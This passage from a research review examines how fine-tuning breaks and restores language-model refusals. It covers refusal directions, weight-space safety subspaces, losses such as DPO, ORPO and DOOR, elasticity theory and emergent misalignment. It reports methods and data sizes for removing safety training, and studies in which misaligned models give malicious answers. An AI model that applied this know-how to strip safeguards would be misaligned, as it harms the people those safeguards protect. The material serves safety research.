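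*Knowing without Acting* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an axis for recognising harm and one for carrying out the refusal. Adding the refusal axis to harmless prompts from one dataset raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 0 to 96 percent, but the rate reached only 42 percent for Mistral 7B and 18 percent for Qwen 2.5. A uniform push towards refusal therefore works much better on some models than on others. *HARC* (2026) proposes a defence that uses fine-tuning to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that suppressing refusal alone becomes harder.

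### Whether safety has its own subspace

A refusal direction describes a model's activations, while fine-tuning changes its weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a small, separate region of weight space responsible for safety in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. If there were such a region, fine-tuning would break refusals by damaging it and restore them by repairing it.

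In one study, researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on harmful answers or on mathematics. Neither kind of fine-tuning changed the weights disproportionately along the main alignment directions.

Those directions affected behaviour somewhat more than random ones did, but this was true for both kinds of training. When the researchers kept three quarters of the directions in the harmful update to Llama 3.2 1B, the model's harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 with the main alignment directions and 3.56 with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to change in general along these directions. Filtering them out of an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers reduced mathematical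 ability as well as harmfulness.

Another of their tests compared the updates from harmful, safety and mathematics training in pairs. If harmful training undid what safety training had done, the harmful and safety updates should occupy similar directions, with opposite signs. They were never the most similar pair, and in some cases they were the least similar. However, the safety updates started from base models, while the harmful ones started from models that already had safety training. Neither update restored a broken model, and the two deliberately used different data, so the test can't rule out that restoring a model reverses the changes that broke it.

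Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions. This is compatible with a refusal direction, because the two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages. The refusal direction is computed only from the difference between those averages.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that a safety subspace exists but is hard to see in ordinary activations because each direction mixes several meanings. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, each ideally with one meaning. The paper proves that identifying the subspace from these features can make the error arbitrarily small, while using the original activations always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that certain features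 are relevant to safety and that they span the safety subspace, so it shows how one could find such a subspace without establishing that real models have one.

Two papers from 2026 study how fine-tuning on harmless tasks erodes a model's safety, but they disagree about the geometry involved. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) concludes that alignment is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions in weight space. Training may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends the training path towards them. The paper derives that, under three geometric conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

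*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by contrast, finds that alignment makes a model's internal safety geometry flatter and more stable. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the representation of safety in place but makes the feed-forward (MLP) blocks in late layers more sensitive to change, which disrupts the routing from that representation to a refusal. This fits well with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal survives. It fits less well with *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, in which restoring an earlier hidden state brought refusals back even though the later layers kept their changes. But that experiment used harmful training data, so the damage may be in a different place than after harmless fine-tuning.

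The fourth-power law probably matters little when harmful data is used to break a model's refusals. It describes how training on something else indirectly affects refusals, whereas training on the 390 breaking pairs directly reduces them from the first step.

How to restore refusal depends on how it was damaged. *RefusalGuard* distinguishes three kinds of damage: the activations for harmful prompts move away from the refusal region, the region itself rotates, or the new task needs the same directions as refusal. Pushing the activations back along the old direction would repair the first kind but might fail after a rotation. Differences in damage could explain why DPO restored some versions of Llama 3.1 completely and others not at all, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure any of the three.

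### What different losses do inside the model

The geometry can explain why the best loss depends on whether training breaks or restores refusals only if different losses affect refusal differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) by training three base models to refuse. They used SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is harmful, and ORPO. The table shows the percentage of 420 harmful prompts, most in jailbreak form, that drew a harmful answer.

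| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

ORPO gave the lowest rate on every model. The ORPO models also refused fewer harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, 32 to 34 percent compared with 36 to 62 percent for plain SFT. In terms of the toy example, ORPO pushed every prompt towards refusal and also separated harmful from harmless prompts better.

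Both kinds of SFT used the same data, made up of 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from the BeaverTails safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set for it from 11,179 BeaverTails prompts. ORPO's advantage may come partly from training on more safety data, but the result is further evidence that it can teach refusal well.

When refusal directions were measured as a difference of averages, those from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other in all three models than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in the late layers.

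But similar directions can have different causes. To find which components produce a refusal, Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt while replacing one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt. They measured how far this moved the model from refusing towards complying, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. A negative value means the component's original output had been moving the model towards complying.

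In Llama after SFT, the largest effect on refusal came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Its effect was −0.33, meaning it suppressed refusals. After ORPO, the same head's effect was only −0.15, and the influence on refusal was spread over many MLP blocks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why refusals withstood jailbreaks better after ORPO.

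The other two models did not show this contrast. In Gemma 2, both losses spread the influence fairly evenly over all the components tested, and in Qwen3 the MLP blocks dominated under both losses. Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.75 for SFT and 0.63 for ORPO in Llama, but only at 0.45 and 0.39 in Gemma 2. For 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same ORPO-trained Gemma 2 model refused in one run but not in another.

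Nguyen and colleagues did not test DPO or breaking refusals, but they tried the crude repair from the toy example, adding the refusal direction to every prompt. With Qwen3 after SFT, the strongest push reduced harmful answers to one set of jailbreaks from 32.8 to 5.6 percent, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 59 to 30 percent. With Gemma 2 after SFT, harmful answers fell only from 43.2 to 35.2 percent, and accuracy did not fall. A uniform push towards refusal can therefore lower accuracy or do little to reduce harmful answers, even in models that have learned to recognise harm.

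The closest evidence for DPO comes from a study of toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with no safety training. Each of its MLP blocks computes a weighted sum of stored vectors, with weights that depend on the current hidden state. The researchers identified vectors that promote insults and obscenities, then used DPO to train the model to prefer clean text.

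DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 without removing the toxic vectors. Every weight vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the hidden states, which now activated the toxic vectors less. A small edit to the weights, with no further training, restored the toxic behaviour and brought the score back to 0.458.

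*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) finds that DPO also increased the activation of neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity, so the model promoted clean language as well as avoiding the toxic vectors.

Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widespread because DPO discourages a model from moving far from its reference version. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this restraint and might make larger changes in fewer places. If they are right, ORPO, which also has no reference model, should alter a model more drastically than DPO. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' reading of Gemma 2's layers. However, Lee, Bai and colleagues did not test their explanation by training a model without the restraint.

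Their results also complicate the geometric argument. DPO more than halved toxicity while barely changing the weights, so small weight changes can have a large effect on behaviour. But DPO was on average the weakest of the three losses at breaking refusals, even though it should be well suited to the task if only a small change is needed.

### Why refusals share a direction

Refusal may depend on so few directions because refusals tend to begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined this in a study of OLMo 2 1B published in August 2026. For an answer that starts with token r, one step of SFT pushes the final hidden state in the direction

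w_r − Σ p_k w_k,

where w_k is the unembedding vector of token k, p_k is its current probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push that contains the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors mostly lies along. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they begin with 16 different tokens equally often. In OLMo, the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

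Labunets tested the effect of varied openings by training OLMo to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and comparing the models once each refused at least 60 percent of the time. With more varied openings, the activation differences had a higher stable rank, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer refusals. The model and dataset are small, but the experiment changed only the wording of the refusals, so it suggests that their fragility comes partly from the training data.

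Labunets also compared the checkpoints that OLMo's developers released after each stage of training. The base model had no refusal direction that this method could detect. The SFT checkpoint had one, and it pointed almost the same way in all later checkpoints. Suppressing it removed many more refusals in the DPO and later checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint. This could mean that DPO made refusal depend more heavily on one direction, but Labunets warns that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any stage, because the checkpoints differ in their data and optimization history as well as their loss. The mathematical derivation covers only SFT and does not extend to DPO.

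In a small test, Labunets started from the finished chat model and took single training steps towards three kinds of answers to harmful prompts: refusals, the complying answers the model gave once its refusals had been suppressed, and random English words. Steps towards refusals moved the model's activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards complying answers or random words moved them the opposite way. The pattern was clearest in the middle of the network.

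At this scale, breaking and restoring refusals are nearly opposite changes to the model, but many more kinds of text push it toward breaking them. Any text that isn't a refusal appears to do this, even an answer labelled as the safer of two.

The same formula may explain why DPO was less likely than ORPO to make intact models less safe, although nobody appears to have tested this explanation. For a pair of answers, DPO's push at the first token is proportional to w₊ − w₋, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. If both answers engage with the question and start with the same token, the difference is zero, so DPO has no effect at that position. An imitation term would still push the model away from refusing and towards that token. That would fit the results for the mostly intact versions of Gemma 2, which LoRA and ORPO both made less safe.

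This explains only part of the asymmetry. In a pair used to break refusals, the preferred answer complies and the other refuses, so w₊ − w₋ points directly away from refusal and DPO should work well. Its weakness at breaking refusals must have another cause, such as a training signal that fades too early.

### Restoring refusals with a single example

Aligning a model for the first time takes much more data than breaking its safeguards, but a broken model has already been through that training. The belief that restoring refusals is harder often comes from comparing breaking with first-time alignment instead of with repair. *LSSF* (2026), for example, states that compromising a model's safeguards is much easier than aligning it, because a small amount of toxic data is enough. The paper's own repair method reuses the earlier safety training. It estimates what that training contributed to the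 weights by reversing the change that harmful fine-tuning makes, and adds the low-rank part of the result back to the unsafe model.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both breaking and restoring refusals with full training runs. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared the losses.) They broke chat models' refusals by SFT on 100 harmful examples, then restored them by SFT on one harmful question with a short refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful test questions that the models failed to refuse.

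| Model | Original | Broken | Restored with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

All three models ended up refusing more than they had originally, but they had not learned to refuse everything. In a version of the experiment that mixed the 100 harmful examples with ordinary training on database queries, the repair reduced Llama's rate of harmful responses from 96.7 percent to zero, while its score on the queries fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. This is what one would expect if the broken models could still recognise harm and had lost only the link between recognising it and refusing.

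The researchers used an optimization procedure to choose the single example from 256 candidates. The result shows that one example can be enough to restore refusals, but it doesn't show how much data is usually needed. The example was also a plain refusal, unlike many of the preferred answers in safe-rlhf.

*Safety at One Shot* uses gradients to explain the result. The gradient from safety examples was concentrated in a few directions, and the main ones were nearly opposite to the gradient from harmful examples. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no special similarity between safety and harmful updates, because they measured something different. They compared the total changes from long training runs that began at different models, while a gradient gives the direction of the next step from one particular model.

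There is therefore evidence from both breaking and restoring refusals on the influence of the refusal direction, on single steps of SFT and on full SFT runs. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels adds a test of ORPO but does not measure the model's internal states. Other parts of the argument rest on evidence from only breaking or only restoring. Researchers have checked that the signal of harmfulness survives when refusals are broken, but apparently not what happens to it when training restores them. The evidence that SFT and ORPO differ in Llama, and that DPO bypasses unwanted behaviour, comes only from training towards refusal. No published study appears to have followed the refusal direction through both breaking and restoring with DPO and ORPO, which is the comparison the geometric explanation most needs.

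## Whether pretraining pulls models away from refusal

Another possible explanation is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Developers first train a model to predict trillions of words of ordinary text, in which people seldom refuse to answer a question, and then teach it to refuse using far less data. This tendency would make refusals easier to break and harder to restore with any loss function.

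Fine-tuned models revert easily in both directions, and chat models whose refusals have been broken recover them quickly. A pull from pretraining that acts equally on every loss also would not explain why the ranking of ORPO and DPO reverses between breaking refusals and restoring them.

### Training as compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a language model as a compression program. Text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store, because a token given probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Pretraining and SFT both minimize this quantity, so a model's loss on a dataset also measures how well it compresses that dataset.

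They define inverse alignment as returning an aligned model to near its starting point. Developers first train an initial model on an alignment dataset. Someone then trains the aligned model on a much smaller dataset until it differs from the initial model by at most a small amount ε, on some chosen measure. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can do this. Removing a chat model's refusals is not enough to meet this definition, because a model that still follows instructions is far from a pretrained model that only continues text.

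The main theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset, a smaller one and a very small new one. Write k for the size of the large dataset divided by that of the smaller one. As the new dataset grows,

rate of change for the smaller dataset = Θ(k × rate of change for the large dataset),

where the changes are in a measure of compression and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor".

Suppose pretraining has 1,000,000 documents and safety training has 1,000, so that k is 1,000, and the new dataset has 100. If the constant is 1 and the new data changes the measure by 0.5 for the safety data, the change for the pretraining data is only 0.0005. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and size times change is 500 for both the pretraining and safety data.

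The proof assumes that k is very large, that the datasets are independent, and that they all spread probability over possible texts according to the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues say the choice of distribution is their main theoretical limitation. For refusals, the independence assumption is at least as doubtful, because the data used to break them directly contradicts the safety data.

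The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last. If only the 1,000 safety examples and the 100 new ones affected how a model answers harmful questions, joint training would leave it refusing about 91 percent of the time. Small datasets can break refusals because the most recent training affects the model much more than its share of the data would suggest.

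The signs are also inconsistent. Ji and colleagues treat a rise in their measure as worse compression, but they define the measure as a constant minus the compression rate. A lower rate means shorter files, so a rise in the measure means better compression. In the theorem, the measure rises for both older datasets. The theorem therefore supports the claim that new data affects the smaller dataset much more, but not the claim that new data makes the model forget that dataset.

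### Resistance and rebound

In their experiments, Ji and colleagues looked for two effects: resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is hard to change, and rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, including the safety dataset BeaverTails, and saved three checkpoints per run. They trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which continues the fine-tuning, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which reverses it. The loss was lower for the reversal in all 27 comparisons. On BeaverTails it was lower by 0.3 to 5 percent for the Llama 2 models and 3 to 17 percent for Llama 3.

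These differences may not measure resistance, because the two directions use different training texts. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, any model trained on those answers will have a lower loss.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails in the other. Models trained on more positive examples had better scores before the negative training, but their scores fell faster during it and ended up worse. The decline levelled off after the initial drop. Ji and colleagues attribute this to resistance, because the model should by then be close to its pretrained state.

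Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining, in checkpoints of the small TinyLlama model taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result comes closest to testing the theorem, because more pretraining raises k while the fine-tuning data stays the same. But a model with more parameters or more pretraining may simply learn faster from any data, including the negative examples.

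In an appendix, Ji and colleagues reversed the order for film reviews, training on negative examples first. The models rebounded again, and larger models rebounded more. A pull towards pretraining could explain this if the pretrained model lies between the positive and negative extremes, which is plausible because the web has plenty of both kinds of review. This explanation is less plausible for refusals, and Ji and colleagues did not report the reversed experiment with safety data.

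*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on elasticity, proposes that reversion comes mainly from examples with large gradients, where the new answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. This suggests a simpler explanation than a pull from pretraining. SFT produces larger updates on tokens to which a model assigns low probability, so the same complying answer changes a model more if it refuses firmly. That could explain why refusal falls faster in such a model, but not why the more thoroughly aligned models ended up worse.

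### A rebound that needs no pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the SFT loss itself. They split the effect of a training step into a rebound, which depends only on the model's current behaviour, and a drive, which depends on the training data. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and changing one token's score leaves the others alone. The refusal rate R then changes in proportion to R(1 − R) × (rebound + drive), with

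rebound = −R Σ a² + (1 − R) Σ b², and
drive = Σ (a − b)p.

Here a is a token's probability among the model's refusals, b is its probability among the model's complying answers, and p is its probability in the training data. The sum Σ a² is 1 if every refusal is the same and 0.1 if ten refusals are equally common.

The next table applies these formulas to an invented model that has one way to refuse and ten equally likely ways to comply. The training answers follow the same pattern.

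| Training data | Refusal rate at start | Rebound | Drive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying answers (breaking) | 0.9 | −0.89 | −0.10 | −0.99 |
| Refusals (restoring) | 0.1 | −0.01 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| Unrelated text | 0.9 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Unrelated text | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

The rebound strongly favours breaking because refusals are so uniform. But that uniformity also gives the restoring data a stronger drive, and when the two effects are added, the totals for breaking and restoring are equal and opposite. Breaking keeps its advantage only when the training data has nothing to do with refusals, which could be why harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

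Huang and colleagues started from base models, which had no safety training, and briefly trained them to follow instructions. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, followed by unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its original level, however long the training on safe answers had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice reverted just as readily when they were then trained on good advice.

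As the formula predicts, models that had learned a single fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied ones, even when the second stage used only general instructions. At least part of the fragility that the elasticity explanation traces to pretraining may therefore come from how developers write refusals.

### Fast restoration after emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as code with security flaws, leads it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and research on it suggests that restoring good behaviour does not take a lot of data. It should take a lot if pretraining pulled models steadily away from good behaviour.

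In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

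Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four open models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Adjusting single features returned misaligned models to near their original behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also locates the cause in directions that exist before fine-tuning. With those directions removed during training, the misalignment did not re-emerge in a second pass through the data. On this account, pretraining makes bad behaviour available without necessarily pulling the model towards it.

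Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a short project at a training programme for alignment researchers, Tennant, Timm and colleagues misaligned smaller open models, then returned them to their original levels of alignment by fine-tuning them on optimistic opinions about the future of AI. A commenter objected that they had not tried unrelated text, which might work equally well by making the model forget the bad training. This would hardly matter to whether pretraining pulls models away from refusal, because a model that becomes well behaved by forgetting its latest training is reverting towards safety.

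Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and a second round of risky advice then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model. The effect on rapid realignment is less clear. The abstract states that it largely disappeared after this correction, while the detailed results still describe realignment soon after it.

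They also found smaller gradients when training on safe advice than on risky advice, and suggest that the model resists misalignment. Elasticity predicts the opposite. The greater length of the safe answers may have contributed to the difference here too.

Emergent misalignment is an imperfect stand-in for broken refusals. Its standard tests use mostly harmless questions, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a benchmark of harmful requests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so this superficial change may be unusually easy to reverse.

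### Restoring refusals with very little data

*Safety at One Shot* provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues repaired broken chat models with a single refusal, and also tried less effective examples on Llama 2 7B Chat. The broken model failed to refuse 95.2 percent of harmful test questions. One example about a single kind of harm cut this to between 0.6 and 16.4 percent, depending on the kind. Examples about malware and financial advice reduced the rate least, while three general refusals brought it to 0.3 percent or less. The choice of example therefore affects how complete the repair is, but even the worst choice removed most of the damage.

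The repair converged within ten passes over the example whether the team had broken Llama 2 with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. It also converged within ten passes for the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If larger models had a stronger pull towards compliance, the 70-billion-parameter version should have been harder to repair. GPT-4.1 recovered fully with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, although the harmful fine-tuning had raised its failure rate only from 0 to 12.4 percent.

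The team attributes this to the shape of the gradient. In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 directions held 92 percent of the squared size of the gradient from one refusal, and those directions overlapped heavily with the ones from all 256 refusals. Different refusals push the model in nearly the same direction, so training on one can have much of the effect of training on many. The drive in Huang and colleagues' formula is strong for the same reason.

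### Whether the models had lost refusal

Elasticity could still be true despite these results if the broken models had kept the ability to refuse. Every model in *Safety at One Shot* had been through safety training, and researchers have found that the internal signal of harmfulness can remain after a model's refusals are broken. The repair may only have reactivated an existing behaviour. Teaching a base model to refuse could still be slow, as we would expect if pretraining pulls models away from refusal.

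Huang and colleagues tested whether safety training still has an effect after further training has reversed the change in a model's safety score. They trained models on safe answers for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until their safety scores returned to the original level, and then on the safe answers again. The models started the last stage with nearly the same score, but those trained longer in the first stage learned faster.

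The first stage also left a measurable trace in the models. For the first of three runs, the table shows the average log-probability per token that Gemma 2 2B gave to the safe answers after its behaviour had reverted.

| Steps of safety training | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 |
| 128 | −1.152 |
| 256 | −1.103 |
| 512 | −1.064 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 |

After 1,024 steps, the safe answers were still about 40 percent more likely per token than in the base model, even though the model behaved no more safely. The other two runs gave almost the same figures. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain a trace that depends on how long the earlier training lasted.

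This is good evidence that breaking a model's refusals can suppress safe behaviour without erasing it. But the last stage reused the answers from the first, so some of the advantage may come from memorising those answers. Repeating the experiment with new questions and differently worded refusals would show how much of the advantage applies to refusal in general.

Retraining can also suppress misalignment without removing it. In the same experiments, models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became misaligned again faster if their first round of bad training had been longer. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT-4o model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. They suggest that unrelated data mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while data from the original domain does more to reverse the training that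 caused it.

It is still unclear whether a quick repair requires earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned after SFT as the ordinary version, but they report re-alignment only for the ordinary one.

### What elasticity predicts for ORPO and DPO

Elasticity can even predict that restoring a chat model's refusals is easy. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, the larger dataset can be either the pretraining data or the main alignment data. If it is the alignment data, and the smaller dataset is the 390 questions used for breaking, new restoring data should disturb the effect of those questions far more than the effect of the original safety training. This prediction depends on which earlier stage the model tends to return to, and the theory doesn't specify that for a model that has been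 through three training stages.

If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, as is usually assumed, breaking refusals should be easier than restoring them with any loss. The 2026 comparison of losses supports this for Gemma 2, whose refusals ORPO broke thoroughly but only partly restored. DPO did the reverse on Llama 3.1, barely breaking the original model's refusals but removing nearly every unsafe answer from the version that ORPO had broken. The restoring data was different and larger, but a strong general pull toward pretrained behavior should have made this result unlikely. In the five-round experiment with ORPO, both breaking and restoring became less effective, whereas a steady pull should have hindered only restoring.

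Even where breaking refusals is easier than restoring them, a pull that adds the same amount to the unsafety score under every loss can't change how the losses rank. The loss that moves the model most is still the best at both breaking and restoring. Ji and colleagues found rebound on film reviews when they used DPO for the second stage as well, and concluded that the choice of algorithm does not affect elasticity. If they are right, elasticity can't explain why one loss is better at breaking refusals and another at restoring them.

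The idea could still hold if DPO resisted the pull better than ORPO does. DPO's reference model discourages drift, including the drift towards pretraining that would help break refusals and hinder restoring them. This would fit the mostly intact versions of Gemma 2, which ORPO made less safe and DPO mostly did not. But when DPO restores refusals, its reference is the broken model, so the same restraint should also slow the repair. Resisting the pull also wouldn't explain how DPO brought some versions of Llama 3.1 well below their original unsafety scores.

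Researchers could test this directly by giving each of TinyLlama's checkpoints the same safety training, then breaking and restoring its refusals with both ORPO and DPO. If pretraining causes the swap, the gap between the two losses should widen with more pretraining.

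## Whether an imitation term helps or hurts when refusals are restored

ORPO trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and DPO does not, so the imitation term could explain why their ranking reverses. Zhang and colleagues think the term helps ORPO break refusals but hinders it in restoring them, because the model learns the wording of safe answers instead of the preference for safety behind them. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, takes almost the opposite view. It argues that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusal and that models need direct training on refusals.

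The experiments conflict less than the arguments. Imitation has tended to work well when models were trained to imitate plain refusals. The Berkeley team's clearest improvement over DPO was on a kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues did not test. The best evidence that imitation generalizes poorly comes from a third study, and that evidence is strong for only one of the study's two models.

### Whether ORPO overfits to safe answers

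Zhang and colleagues base their claim on the restoring data, which is more varied than the templated refusals in the breaking data. ORPO and SFT learn these varied safe answers token by token, which the researchers think makes both methods overfit to "surface-level linguistic patterns". DPO only has to learn which answer in a pair is less harmful, and they expect this to carry over better to new questions.

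The paper did not directly test whether ORPO overfits. An overfit model does well on its training questions and badly on new ones, but the paper reports no scores on the training questions. ORPO's final scores of about 0.4 could also come from copying preferred answers that comply with harmful requests. Running the three judges on the preferred answers in safe-rlhf would help distinguish these explanations. If the judges rated about 40 percent of them unsafe, ORPO would have generalized well from flawed examples. If they rated almost none unsafe, overfitting would be more likely.

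ORPO's success in the experiment with swapped labels limits the claim. Learning the wording does no harm when the wording is itself a refusal.

DPO can also be sensitive to how the preferred answers are worded. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of preferred answers for DPO safety training. Refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while refusals the model had generated itself had neither effect. The report's explanation is that the model was unlikely to produce the human refusals itself, so training had to force it towards unfamiliar text. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but the result suggests that the choice of answers still matters without an imitation term.

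### The gradient argument against DPO

The Berkeley team starts from a simple case in which each answer is a single token. Write s₊ and s₋ for the scores of the refusal and the harmful answer before softmax turns them into probabilities. Leaving out a factor of β, DPO moves the model in the direction

w × (gradient of s₊ − gradient of s₋),

where w is the same fading weight that may limit DPO in breaking refusals. The team's concern is that a refusal can stop gaining probability after a small relative gain, even if it is still unlikely.

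Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate terms:

−log P₊ − (2/β) log σ(−β log(P₋/Q₋)).

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer, and Q₋ is the harmful answer's probability under the reference model. The first term is the SFT loss on the refusal. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Together they move the model in the direction

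gradient of log P₊ − v × gradient of log P₋, with v = 2ρ/(1 + ρ) and ρ = (P₋/Q₋)^β.

The weight v starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the harmful answer disappears. The refusal has no such weight, and the paper describes its learning rate as always 1. That is slightly exaggerated, because SFT's push on the refusal's own score is 1 − P₊, which shrinks as the refusal becomes certain. But SFT's push depends on how likely the refusal is now, whereas DPO's depends on how far apart the two answers have moved in likelihood.

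The next table shows the push on the refusal's score at three points in training, calculated with the team's β of 0.5. The broken model is invented and starts with a probability of 0.01 for refusing, 0.95 for complying and 0.04 for hedging.

| Refusal's probability | Harmful answer's probability | DPO | SFT | DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
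| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

When the two answers are equally likely, DPO has lost about four fifths of its push and SFT about two fifths. How much DPO loses depends on β. At 0.1, a common setting, its push at that point would still be 0.39.

The team's second objection is that DPO doesn't lower the scores of answers outside the pair. The hedging answer's score stays the same, so its probability rises from 0.04 to 0.17 by the second row as the harmful answer's probability falls. DOOR also lowers the scores of other answers, which the team expects to help on unfamiliar questions. Their derivation drops the 2 from v, which makes this effect seem present from the first step. With the 2 included, the effect starts at zero and grows as the harmful answer becomes less likely.

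Both objections describe what DPO might do, but neither proves that it fails. Real answers have many tokens, and an update on one token affects the others.

### DPO, SFT and DOOR against attacks

The Berkeley team tested the losses on the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which already had safety training. The safety data had 400 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The original chat model generated the refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand. To preserve general ability, they mixed in SFT on 400 ordinary instructions. The SFT and DOOR runs also included examples in which an answer starts harmful and then turns into a refusal.

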